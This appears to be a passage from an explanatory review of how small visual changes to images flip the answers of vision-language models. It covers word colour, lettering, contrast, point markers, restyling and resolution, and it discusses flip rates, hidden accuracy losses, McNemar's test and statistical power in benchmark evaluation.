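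Studies do agree that different models tend to flip on some of the same questions, but the overlap is limited. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 when two models' flips are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Between pairs of five open models, the correlation ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 and was highest for the two Qwen models. If the published rates for Claude and Qwen3-VL-8B under exposure changes cover the same questions, their odds ratio of 5.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The questions on which one model flips are therefore only a rough guide to where another will.

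### Do larger models flip less?

Larger models don't generally change their answers less often than smaller ones. The table gives any-flip rates over all the changes in each study, for models of different sizes from the same family. B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and MMMU-Pro is derived from the MMMU test.

| Questions | Family | Any-flip rate by size |
|---|---|---|
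| NaturalBench | Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: 52%, 7B: 36% |
| SEEDBench | Qwen3-VL | 2B: 37.6%, 4B: 47.6%, 8B: 39.7% |
| SEEDBench | LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B: 19.9%, 7B: 25.5% |
| SEEDBench | Gemma-3 | 4B: 47.1%, 12B: 67.1% |
| MMMU | Qwen3-VL | 2B: 45.3%, 4B: 70.5%, 8B: 61.2% |
| MMMU | LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B: 24.9%, 7B: 33.3% |
| MMMU | Gemma-3 | 4B: 44.3%, 12B: 54.0% |

The NaturalBench figures come from Rosenfeld and colleagues and the others from Wani and colleagues, who conclude that robustness doesn't improve with size. Their results support the claim that there is no general improvement, but they don't show that larger models are always less stable. The 8B Qwen model changed its answers less often than the 4B model on both tests. The smallest LLaVA model was right on only 33 per cent of the four-option SEEDBench questions, not far above guessing, and a model that gets little information from the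 picture is less likely to change its answer when the picture changes.

The scoring method also casts doubt on the flip rates. Wani and colleagues tested a 32B Qwen model that had an any-flip rate of 54.7 per cent on SEEDBench, but its accuracy was only 44.1 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent for the 8B model. They attribute the lower accuracy to the scoring and don't rely on the 32B result. If scoring errors affected one model that much, they may also have affected the flip rates of others, though probably less.

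Saxena and colleagues found a somewhat more favourable pattern for accuracy. On MMBench, the average accuracy loss shrank by 0.4 to 1.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters in all three families with more than one model size. On MMMU-Pro, it also shrank with size for InternVL and Molmo, but grew by almost 3 points per tenfold increase for Qwen. Each trend is based on two or three models. The largest Qwen model also uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so it isn't obvious which number to count as its size. Having the images as well as the text raised its accuracy more than it did for the smaller Qwen models, so its accuracy could fall further when the images changed.

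The same trade-off appears when a model reasons before it answers. On MMMU-Pro, the direct version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2 per cent on clean images and lost about 0.5 points on average over the 133 settings, with a largest loss of 9.0 points. The version that reasons at length scored 50.0 per cent on clean images and lost 3.8 points on average, with a largest loss of 23.1 points. It was still more accurate on average over the settings, at about 46 per cent compared with 35.

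## How much do colour, lettering, drawing style and markers change answers?

Shifts, rotations and exposure changes resemble the effects of taking or processing a photograph. Documents, charts and annotated pictures also vary in ways their makers choose, such as the colour of a word, its typeface or the shape of a pointer. These choices usually don't change the correct answer, but some make the content easier or harder to see. A changed answer is an error only if the altered image still supports the original answer.

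### Coloured words

*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) rendered 100 short sentences as images and asked four open models whether the sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. Each sentence mixed praise and criticism, as in "The new system is excellent but has terrible design". In the base image, every word was black. The 36 variants recoloured either the positive or the negative words in one of six hues, at one of three intensities. Even the most intense colours were fairly dark against the white background, so legibility is unlikely to explain the results.

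Ide and colleagues scored a positive label as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The sentiment bias of a condition is its average score minus the average score for all-black text. The range is the highest bias minus the lowest across all the colours. The last column comes from a second set of 100 longer sentences, each with praise in one half and criticism in the other.

| Model | Most positive bias | Most negative bias | Range, short sentences | Range, long sentences |
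|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Qwen2-VL's labels became most positive when the positive words were green or blue, and most negative when the negative words were red. One label can move the total by at most two, so a bias of −0.48 means that at least 24 of the 100 labels changed. More may have changed, because upward and downward moves cancel, as flips do in an accuracy difference. For the same reason, LLaVA-Mistral's labels may have changed even though its bias values are near zero.

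These are the extremes of 36 conditions, so a typical colour has a smaller effect. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the models ran without random sampling, and stronger colours tended to produce larger shifts for Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2. The new labels may not be wrong, though. A sentence that mixes praise and criticism has no obvious correct label, and writers do use colour for emphasis. Ide and colleagues argue that people treat such colouring as decoration, but they didn't test any human readers. Sentences with only positive words would make a cleaner test because their correct label is clear.

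On the long sentences, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-Mistral always gave the sentiment of the second half, whatever the colours. Qwen2-VL had been the most colour-sensitive model but now showed no measured sensitivity, only because the first half of each sentence no longer affected its answer. Ide and colleagues conclude that colour becomes secondary when position dominates. IDEFICS2 is an exception. Its labels matched the first half in 93 per cent of cases, but its range grew to 0.78.

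To look for a cause, Ide and colleagues measured how hue affects CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a common space. Colouring single words green moved them towards "good" in that space, and colouring them blue moved them towards "bad". Both colours made Qwen2-VL's labels more positive, so the CLIP result fits the effect of green but not that of blue.

### Faint text

Ide and colleagues also reduced the contrast of text. They rendered 100 reading-comprehension questions and their passages as images, with the text in six shades of grey from nearly black (1) to nearly white (240, where white is 255). In one test, they kept a single decoy word black, choosing the word in the passage closest in meaning to the correct answer, and counted how often the model's output contained it.

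| Model | Grey level 1 | 64 | 128 | 192 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2-8B | 24% | 24% | 27% | 32% | 36% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 27% | 26% | 24% | 24% | 27% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 19% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 6% |

IDEFICS2 included the decoy in 24 per cent of its outputs even at grey level 1, where the decoy barely stands out. Contrast can therefore explain only the rise from 24 to 36 per cent, which is 12 questions. For Qwen2-VL, the rise is two questions. Qwen2-VL was also the only model that could do the task, with an average F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.75, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the other three.

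Very low contrast removes information, so it isn't an irrelevant change. People would also struggle to read a passage in grey 240 on white, and a model that can make out only one black word has little else to base an answer on. When Ide and colleagues had each model read single words at different contrasts, accuracy jumped from low to high within a narrow range. Where that range fell depended on the model and the size of the letters, so the same small loss of contrast can make text unreadable for one model but not for another.

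A fair test of contrast has to stay above that range. Qwen2-VL, the only model in the study that could read text competently, had a decoy rate that stayed at 4 per cent between grey levels 1 and 128, where people can read the text easily. It therefore showed almost no sign of being sensitive to contrast when the text was legible.

### Lettering

Wang, Larson and Zhao (2026), in *Revealing the Impact of Visual Text Style on Attribute-based Descriptions*, dealt with legibility by keeping only the words the models had read correctly. They wrote the names of cat and dog breeds in a plain style (black, sans-serif) or a decorative style (script fonts in randomly chosen colours), then asked GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-3B to list adjectives for the breed. For each of 32 breeds, they used 36 images per style, five wordings of the request and five repeats, which gave 900 lists per style from each model.

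Wang and colleagues compared the two sets of lists using the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|,

where P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of all listed terms that are w in the plain and the decorative condition. A distance of 0.1 means that replacing a tenth of the terms would make the two distributions equal. The distance was above zero for every breed, and Qwen appeared more sensitive to style than GPT-4o-mini.

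A distance above zero is weak evidence by itself, since two limited samples of lists would differ somewhat even if lettering had no effect. Wang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for every breed, but their test treats the terms as independent observations, and five repeats at temperature 0 are probably near-copies of each other. Comparing single fonts gives stronger evidence. For both models, the average distance was greater between a plain and a decorative font than between two fonts of the same style. Sampling noise affects both averages, so it can't easily explain the difference.

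For 13 of the 32 breeds, the three adjectives that Qwen listed most often differed between plain and decorative lettering. For the pug, "small" was in the top three with plain lettering but was replaced by "playful" with decorative lettering. A pug can be both, so neither answer is wrong. If the third and fourth adjectives are nearly tied, even a slight shift in frequency can change the top three. The study is good evidence that the look of a word can affect an answer even after the model has read the word correctly, but it doesn't show that the answers get worse. The decorative names varied in colour as well as font, so the study also can't separate the effects of the two.

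*VISTA-Bench* (2026) measured accuracy on questions rendered as images. Accuracy was generally stable across standard fonts, but Brush Script caused a clearer drop for Qwen3-VL-32B on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Brush Script is harder to read, so the drop may come from misread words.

Together with Wang and colleagues' results, *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) suggests that lettering can change a model's answer even when the model can't identify the style, although the two studies tested different models and styles. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, most models named the colour of text almost perfectly, but the best model identified font style in only 33.6 per cent of cases. Guessing among the four styles (regular, bold, italic and bold italic) would give 25 per cent. The most common error was to label other styles as regular, which happened with 80 per cent of the italic samples.

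### Markers and the ranking of models

Some questions refer to points in a picture, so the test's designer has to choose how to mark them. BLINK, a widely used test of visual perception, includes two such tasks. In relative depth, the model picks which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In semantic correspondence, the model is given a reference point in one picture and picks the matching point from those marked in another, such as the point on the same part of an animal.

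Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, redrew the markers and tested nine models. The default marker was a small red circle with a label above it. Sixteen variants changed the circle's colour, shape or size, or the label's size, position or characters. They also built a larger test, VPBench, with 35,088 annotated images made from just over 2,000 questions.

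A slightly larger marker lifts InternVL3-8B, a small open model, above Gemini 2.5 Pro on BLINK's depth task. The published scores are all multiples of 1/85, so each can be converted to a number of correct answers out of 85.

| Model | Default marker | Square marker | Larger label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 76 (1st) | 77 (1st) | 73 (1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 (joint 2nd) | 72 (2nd) | 65 (5th) |
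| InternVL3-8B | 65 (joint 4th) | 54 (8th) | 66 (joint 3rd) |

When the label was enlarged but the circle was not, InternVL3 gained one correct answer and Gemini lost one, which was enough to reverse their order. Feng and colleagues chose both the marker and the set of questions to favour this outcome, because they wanted to show that someone could manipulate a ranking. The result therefore doesn't indicate how often a ranking would change by accident. The square marker had a larger effect and reduced InternVL3's correct answers by a net 11.

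A change in ranking can matter even when no model's accuracy moves much, because people often use these tests to choose between models or to claim that a new one is better. Suppose one model leads another by g points, and a new marker changes their accuracies by d₁ and d₂. The new lead is

g + d₁ − d₂.

Changing the marker doesn't affect one model's lead over another if both lose the same amount of accuracy, but a small lead can disappear or reverse if the change affects them differently. VPBench's correspondence task has examples of both. The table gives accuracy with the default marker, then the change in percentage points for four of the variants.

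| Model | Default | Blue marker | Label on the right | Labels 1, 2, 3 | Smallest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | −2.1 | −1.8 | −3.1 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8% | −4.0 | −1.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | +0.1 | −4.1 | −0.9 | −17.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | −0.1 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.8% | −0.9 | −4.4 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | −2.1 | −4.4 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
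| InternVL3-8B | 36.9% | −2.6 | −1.6 | −4.5 | −10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.3% | −1.1 | −3.8 | −1.0 | −7.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 30.7% | −1.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

Moving the label to the right lowered every model's accuracy but didn't change their ranking. Using 1, 2 and 3 as labels lowered Gemini Pro's accuracy by 3.1 points and raised Gemini Flash's by 0.6, which turned Pro's 1.2-point lead into a 2.5-point lead for Flash. Each change is small, but together they would change which of the two models someone picks.

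Llama 4 Scout lost 17.1 points and fell from third to sixth place with the smallest label. This was the largest effect, but also the hardest to interpret, because the label identifies the point the question is about, and a model that can't read it lacks information it needs to answer. In the other 15 conditions, no model moved by more than one place. Changing a marker from red to blue only made InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL swap places on this task, although Feng and colleagues write that it can "completely change rankings". The colour change mattered more on VPBench's depth task, where Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers and Flash came first with blue ones.

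Models that are nearly tied can also swap ranks by chance. When Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from VPBench and kept the default marker, the rankings varied considerably between sets. At 50 per cent accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points, far more than the gap between many adjacent models in the table.

Feng and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to separate the effect of the marker from this noise. They resampled the questions many times, calculated the accuracy difference between the two markers on each sample, and called the difference significant if the middle 95 per cent of the results excluded zero. Every model had at least one marker with a significant effect. That is a weak standard, because a model with no real effects would still have a 56 per cent chance of at least one significant result in 16 independent comparisons.

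Some of the effects are still too large to dismiss. Placing the label on the left lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by 6.0 points and GPT-4o's by 5.9. If the correspondence task has about 1,000 questions and a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error of each difference is about 1.4 points. Chance would rarely produce even one 6-point drop across all 144 combinations of model and marker. The label stays the same size, so these drops are good evidence of brittleness unless moving it often hides it or makes it unclear which point it marks. Changing the marker's colour is an even cleaner test, although a blue circle could be hard to see against the sky.

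Feng and colleagues also define a ratio R, which divides the variance of the difference between two markers, averaged over the variants, by the variance of the default accuracy. They read a value of 1 or more as a sign that changing the marker perturbs accuracy at least as much as resampling the questions. In terms of harmful flips H, helpful flips G and base accuracy a, the ratio for one variant is

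R = (H + G − (H − G)²) / (a(1 − a)).

R therefore depends mainly on how many answers change between right and wrong, so it measures inconsistency better than it measures changes in accuracy. It can be high even when accuracy stays the same. For example, if accuracy is 60 per cent with both markers, R = 1 means that 24 per cent of the answers changed between right and wrong.

### Colour and size in counting

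An average over several models can hide changes, much as an accuracy difference hides flips. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMCountBench, which asks models to count triangles, squares and circles. The standard pictures contain one, two or three kinds of shape, with 1 to 20 of each, all drawn with black outlines at the same size. There are 200 questions each for pictures with one, two and three kinds. Guo and colleagues then gave the shapes random colours in one condition and random sizes in another.

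Random colours notably raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V and substantially lowered that of Ernie 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B. Such gains and losses can cancel out in an average across models, and they can also change which model ranks higher. On the standard pictures, Qwen2.5-72B got 53 per cent of the counts right and GLM-4.5V got 49 per cent, so GLM-4.5V would move ahead if its gain and Qwen2.5-72B's loss added up to more than 4 points.

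Colour doesn't change the number of shapes, so the correct answer stays the same. But varied colours can make neighbouring shapes easier to tell apart, which is how Guo and colleagues explain the gains. A model that counts better with this help isn't necessarily brittle. The losses are stronger evidence of brittleness, because varied colours shouldn't make counting harder as long as every shape stays clearly visible against the white background. Guo and colleagues suggest that Ernie and Qwen may rely on colour distributions from their training data, but they don't test this.

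In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, GLM-4.5V was the only model that was poor at naming the colour of text, with 19 to 40 per cent correct depending on the colour. If its counting gain is real, colour can help a model separate objects even when it can't reliably name the colours. But counting and naming colours are very different tasks, and the low scores might partly reflect the form of its answers.

Random sizes generally had less effect than random colours. It is also harder to say that size is irrelevant to the task, because a smaller shape has fewer pixels to recognise it by. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error for pictures with one kind of shape is about 3.5 percentage points in each condition, so small changes in accuracy could be due to chance. Counting how often the answer changes between matched pictures, with every shape in the same place, would give a more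 precise result.

### Restyled photographs

For the restyling task in *MM-R3*, Chou and colleagues redrew 1,332 photographs of landmarks and interiors in four styles. One was greyscale, and the other three, called Candy, Mosaic and Udnie, imitate coloured artwork. Models had to describe the place in two sentences. As with the masking task, the table compares consistency accuracy across versions of an image with that over four runs on the same image.

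| Model | Same image four times | Four styles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 79.6% | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75.9% | 53.4% | 22.5 points |
| MoE-LLaVA | 95.8% | 70.3% | 25.5 points |
| GPT-4V | 97.7% | 52.6% | 45.2 points |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.3% | 23.1% | 54.2 points |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The drops also include the effect of detail lost in restyling. People who checked 300 restyled images judged only 86 per cent equivalent in meaning to the original. If the remaining 14 per cent are spread at random, about 26 per cent of pairs contain at least one faulty image. Faulty images could therefore account for all of GPT-4o's drop and most of the drops for Gemini and MoE-LLaVA, but not for those of GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat.

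Resolution also had a large effect. MoE-LLaVA's consistency was 41.6 per cent when Chou and colleagues reduced the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels before restyling them, and 75.4 per cent at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The five other open models also became more consistent as resolution rose. The style filter destroys more of the scene when the photograph has fewer pixels, so part of the inconsistency comes from missing visual detail.

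Asking a model to describe a place creates a further problem, because a good description can mention colours. For one photograph of a bus interior, Qwen-VL-Chat described the Candy version as having a yellow and blue interior with red seats, and the greyscale version as an empty bus with many seats and windows. Both answers may fit the picture the model saw. It described the Mosaic version as a stained-glass window showing a car with seats for five people, which was a clearer failure. A question such as "Is this the inside of a bus?" has the same correct answer in every style that leaves the bus recognisable, so a changed answer would be much better evidence of brittleness than two differently worded descriptions.

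## When does a small accuracy difference show that a model is robust?

A small accuracy difference means that the model got about as many answers right with a visual change as without it on one set of questions. This is evidence of robustness only if few individual answers changed, accuracy did not fall sharply for any group of questions or any single condition, and the model needed the images to reach its score.

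### Flips that cancel

In case B of the 1,000-question example, 110 harmful and 100 helpful flips lower accuracy by only one percentage point. How much the harmful and helpful flips cancel out depends on how strong the visual change is. The table gives the average flip rates that Saxena and colleagues measured for their graded changes, as percentages of all questions.

| Strength | MMBench: harmful | MMBench: helpful | Share offset | MMMU-Pro: harmful | MMMU-Pro: helpful | Share offset |
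|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.79 | 1.05 | 59% | 2.16 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Medium | 3.37 | 1.49 | 44% | 3.20 | 2.31 | 72% |
| High | 6.33 | 1.78 | 28% | 4.47 | 2.82 | 63% |

Mild changes flip the fewest answers between right and wrong, but they are also where helpful flips offset the largest share of harmful ones. On MMMU-Pro, a typical mild change flipped 3.9 per cent of answers but lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

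*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small accuracy difference can hide a larger number of changed answers. It compares text-only language models before and after compression, which reduces the memory or computation a model needs, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

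The near balance is puzzling because a right answer can change to any of several wrong ones, while a wrong answer becomes right only if it changes to the one correct option. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margin in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, which has four options per question, Llama-2-70B's margin averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one form of 4-bit compression changed 13.2 per cent of them but only 5.0 per cent of the right ones.

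Those rates alone don't keep accuracy steady. If accuracy were 60 per cent, 3.0 per cent of all answers would go from right to wrong, and 5.3 per cent would start out wrong and change. Accuracy would hold steady only if 57 per cent of those changed wrong answers became right, whereas choosing at random among the remaining options would make 33 per cent right. Dutta and colleagues note that the real share is usually above a third, because when a model is wrong, its second choice is often the right answer. Gains and losses therefore tend to cancel, but they may not for a particular model or change.

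In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right, so 34 per cent changed while accuracy stayed the same. Singh warns against treating that case as typical, because equal counts arise more easily by chance in a small test. Across the 145 comparisons, the median share of answers that changed in this way was 7.2 per cent.

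Across all 1,707 comparisons, the median share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the median accuracy difference. This ratio won't necessarily hold for other tests. It will tend to be higher on longer tests, because chance differences in accuracy shrink as a test gets longer while the share of changed answers doesn't.

### Losses hidden in an average

When a visual change lowers accuracy on only some of the questions, the drop in overall accuracy equals the drop on those questions multiplied by their share of the total. If 5 per cent of the questions ask about small print and the change lowers accuracy by 20 points on those alone, overall accuracy falls by one point. Anyone who uses the model mainly to read small print would see the 20-point loss.

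Saxena and colleagues' results show milder versions of this. Averaged over all models and changes, MMBench accuracy fell by about 2.5 points, but it fell by 5.3 points on questions about image style and on those that compare attributes. MMMU-Pro accuracy fell by about 1.1 points on average, but by 4.8 points in art and 3.9 in music. Part of this gap is probably noise, since art and music had the largest losses of the 30 subjects and the sample averages fewer than 20 questions per subject. A tester who expects accuracy to fall on a particular kind of question should name it beforehand and include enough examples to measure it separately.

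Averaging over conditions can also hide a large loss. The strongest upsampling lowered InternVL3.5-14B's MMBench accuracy by 29.4 points, but it contributes only 29.4 / 133, or about 0.2 points, to the model's average loss of about 2.7 points.

Reporting the worst loss alongside the average still doesn't show how many settings cause large losses. Qwen3-VL-30B and InternVL3.5-14B had the same worst loss, but Qwen3-VL-30B lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in only 5 of the 133 settings, compared with 12 for InternVL3.5-14B. An average also gives each setting equal weight, although users are unlikely to encounter them equally often.

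### Models with little accuracy to lose

A small accuracy difference does not show that a model is robust if the model is guessing. A model that picks among four options at random will change about three quarters of its answers when an irrelevant attribute changes, but its accuracy will stay near 25 per cent.

Models often score above chance even without the images. Random guessing on MMMU-Pro would score 10 per cent, but the nine models Saxena and colleagues compared scored 20 to 27 per cent without images and 31 to 42 per cent with them. If a model scores only slightly better with images than without them, its accuracy can fall very little even when a visual change makes every image useless to it.

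*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a system that lets a text-only language model take in pictures through an added component. On eight tasks that each involve several images, the system scored 39.6 per cent with the images and 37.8 per cent without them. Blurring the images beyond recognition might therefore lower its score by only about 2 points.

The small gap doesn't mean the images had no effect. With images, 44.5 per cent of the system's responses contained no usable answer, compared with 1.7 per cent without. If the unusable responses counted as wrong, the system was right on about 71 per cent of the questions it answered. A visual change could then raise or lower accuracy just by changing how often the system gives a usable answer, regardless of how well it interprets the images.

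### Questions that don't need the image

A model can score well and still depend little on the images, if it can work out the answers from the text. Saxena and colleagues measure this dependence by the visual gain, the points of accuracy that the clean images add, and use it to rescale accuracy losses:

relative corruption error = (accuracy loss / visual gain) × 100%.

A relative corruption error of 100 per cent means the visual change cancels the whole benefit of having the image. The table applies this measure to mild glass blur, the most harmful mild change for most of the models. Losses and gains are in percentage points.

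| Model | MMBench: gain | Loss | Relative error | MMMU-Pro: gain | Loss | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.2 | 7.0 | 15% | 7.1 | 2.8 | 39% |
| Molmo2-8B | 48.4 | 6.3 | 13% | 7.4 | 4.0 | 54% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.1 | 10.7 | 24% | 10.8 | 8.9 | 82% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 44.5 | 9.5 | 21% | 15.1 | 5.9 | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 47.7 | 5.6 | 12% | 17.0 | 6.8 | 40% |

A small drop in accuracy can be a large share of what the images added to a model's score. Glass blur lowered Molmo2-8B's accuracy by 4.0 points on MMMU-Pro and 6.3 points on MMBench. But the images had added only 7.4 points to its MMMU-Pro score, so the blur removed more than half of their contribution there, compared with about an eighth on MMBench. Measuring losses as a share of the images' contribution can also change which model looks more robust. On MMMU-Pro, Molmo2-8B lost fewer points than Qwen3-VL-30B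 but a larger share of what the images had added.

Visual gain is itself an accuracy difference, so answers that the images correct can cancel out answers that they make wrong. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, images raised accuracy on accounting questions from 36.7 to 56.7 per cent and lowered it on art questions from 63.3 to 56.7. On a task about the lightness of surfaces, they lowered it by 14.1 points. The images clearly affected those answers, but a relative corruption error computed from a negative visual gain would be meaningless. Counting harmful and helpful flips between the no-image and clean-image answers would show how much the model relies on the images.

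Newer and stronger models have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their original accuracy on average. A model that scores 80 per cent with images and keeps three quarters of that without them scores 60 per cent, so its visual gain is 20 points. However, the ratio doesn't correct for guessing, and a model that guesses on two-option questions when it has no image would still keep a large share of its score.

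The baseline also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they left the image out without saying so. A study that uses the guessing prompt will therefore report a larger visual gain and smaller relative errors for the same model.

Some figures overstate how many questions can be answered without the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46 per cent) were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. Like an any-flip rate, that share rises with the number of models. Five models guessing at random would produce at least one correct answer on 76 per cent of four-option questions.

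A small accuracy loss is much better evidence that a model still gets what it needs from an altered image when the test's questions are hard to answer without the image. Test designers can build such tests. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 points on the benchmark's easiest form of question. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of 522 visual tasks on all three attempts when the pictures and videos were removed.

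### McNemar's test

Even on a suitable test, a small accuracy difference may be due to the particular questions in the sample. The usual check for paired data is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, those in which the model is right on one image and wrong on the other. If the visual change had no overall effect on accuracy, each discordant pair would be equally likely to be a harmful or a helpful flip. With H harmful and G helpful flips (here as counts), the exact test's p-value is the probability that H + G fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as H to G. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

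For larger counts, (H − G)² / (H + G) approximately follows a standard chi-square distribution. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the exact version of the test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs, as is common practice.

In case A, all 10 discordant pairs are harmful flips. Ten fair coin tosses all land on the same side with probability 2 × 0.5¹⁰, so p is about 0.002. In case B the split is 110 to 100, and the exact p is about 0.53 (the chi-square approximation gives 0.49). McNemar's test therefore finds a significant difference for the model that changed 1 per cent of its answers, but not for the one that changed 25 per cent. It tests whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other, and uses the total number of flips only to judge whether the imbalance could be due to chance. It excludes the 40 changes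 from one wrong answer to another in case B.

A confidence interval shows the same contrast in points of accuracy. With h and g as the shares of harmful and helpful flips among n questions, the standard error of the accuracy difference is

√((h + g − (h − g)²) / n).

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −1.0 points | −1.0 points |
| Standard error | 0.3 points | 1.4 points |
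| 95% interval | −1.6 to −0.4 | −3.8 to +1.8 |
| Exact McNemar p | 0.002 | 0.53 |

If we treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, both intervals would run from about −4.5 to +2.5, and we would miss the loss in case A.

*ResVision* (2026) reports two real results much like these. It compares two methods of resizing and inspecting images for the VLM Kimi K3. The new method gained almost the same amount on two benchmarks, 0.87 and 0.89 points. On one it won 4 questions and lost 2, and on the other it won 16 and lost 15. Neither gain is significant (p = 0.69 and 1.0), but the change in method flipped about five times as many answers between right and wrong on the second benchmark.

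The test can also give a significant result when the accuracy difference is small. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the exact test after rewording questions or shuffling their options. One Qwen result was significant although accuracy changed by only 1.8 points, with many flips in both directions. In other cases in the same study, accuracy fell by up to 24.8 points, so readers can infer little about the size of a change from significance alone.

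Adding questions that the model always gets right shrinks the accuracy difference but doesn't affect McNemar's test. Adding 1,000 such questions to case A would halve the accuracy loss to 0.5 points and leave p at 0.002.

### Should flips count if accuracy hasn't fallen?

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, argue that the right test is directional, so they report one-sided p-values for whether accuracy got worse. They object to flip rates as a measure of damage because flips also occur when the model has not changed. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 text questions in several versions and compared each with the original run.

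| Version | Accuracy loss | Answers that changed between right and wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | −0.02 points | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Same model, different hardware | −0.14 points | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8-bit compression of the model | −0.04 points | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored context | 0.79 points | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit compression of the weights | 1.73 points | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |

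The two 8-bit versions changed almost the same share of answers, but only one lost accuracy. A rule that rejects any version that changes more than 5 per cent of answers would reject both, and Kübler and colleagues suggest that rejecting the one that kept its accuracy would be a false alarm.

Flagging changed answers when accuracy stays the same would be a false alarm only if lost accuracy were the sole concern. The 8-bit version with unchanged accuracy still changed about 7 percentage points more answers than a rerun did, and anyone who depended on one of those answers would notice. The reruns by Kübler and colleagues provide a "no effect" hypothesis for these flips, which is that a change causes no more flips than a rerun does, although they argue that no principled hypothesis of this kind exists.

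Dutta and colleagues offer some evidence that flips matter beyond the questions on which they occur. Compressed models with many flips did clearly worse than the originals in free-form conversation on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, although their accuracy on standard tests was similar. This result concerns compression, and neither study addresses whether a VLM that flips often under small image shifts also describes pictures less well.

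### "Not significant" is not "no effect"

A p-value of 0.53 in case B doesn't show that the change left accuracy alone. The interval includes a loss of 3.8 points, and a test with so many flips could easily miss a real loss. The chance that a test detects an effect of a given size is its power. For McNemar's test with the usual 0.05 threshold, 80 per cent power requires roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / δ²

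questions, where f is the share of answers that change between right and wrong and δ is the true accuracy difference. To detect a one-point loss, a test with the flip rate of case A needs about 800 questions, and one with the flip rate of case B needs about 16,500. With only 1,000 questions, case B's test would detect a true one-point loss about one time in ten. An erratic model is thus harder to convict of losing accuracy than a steady one.

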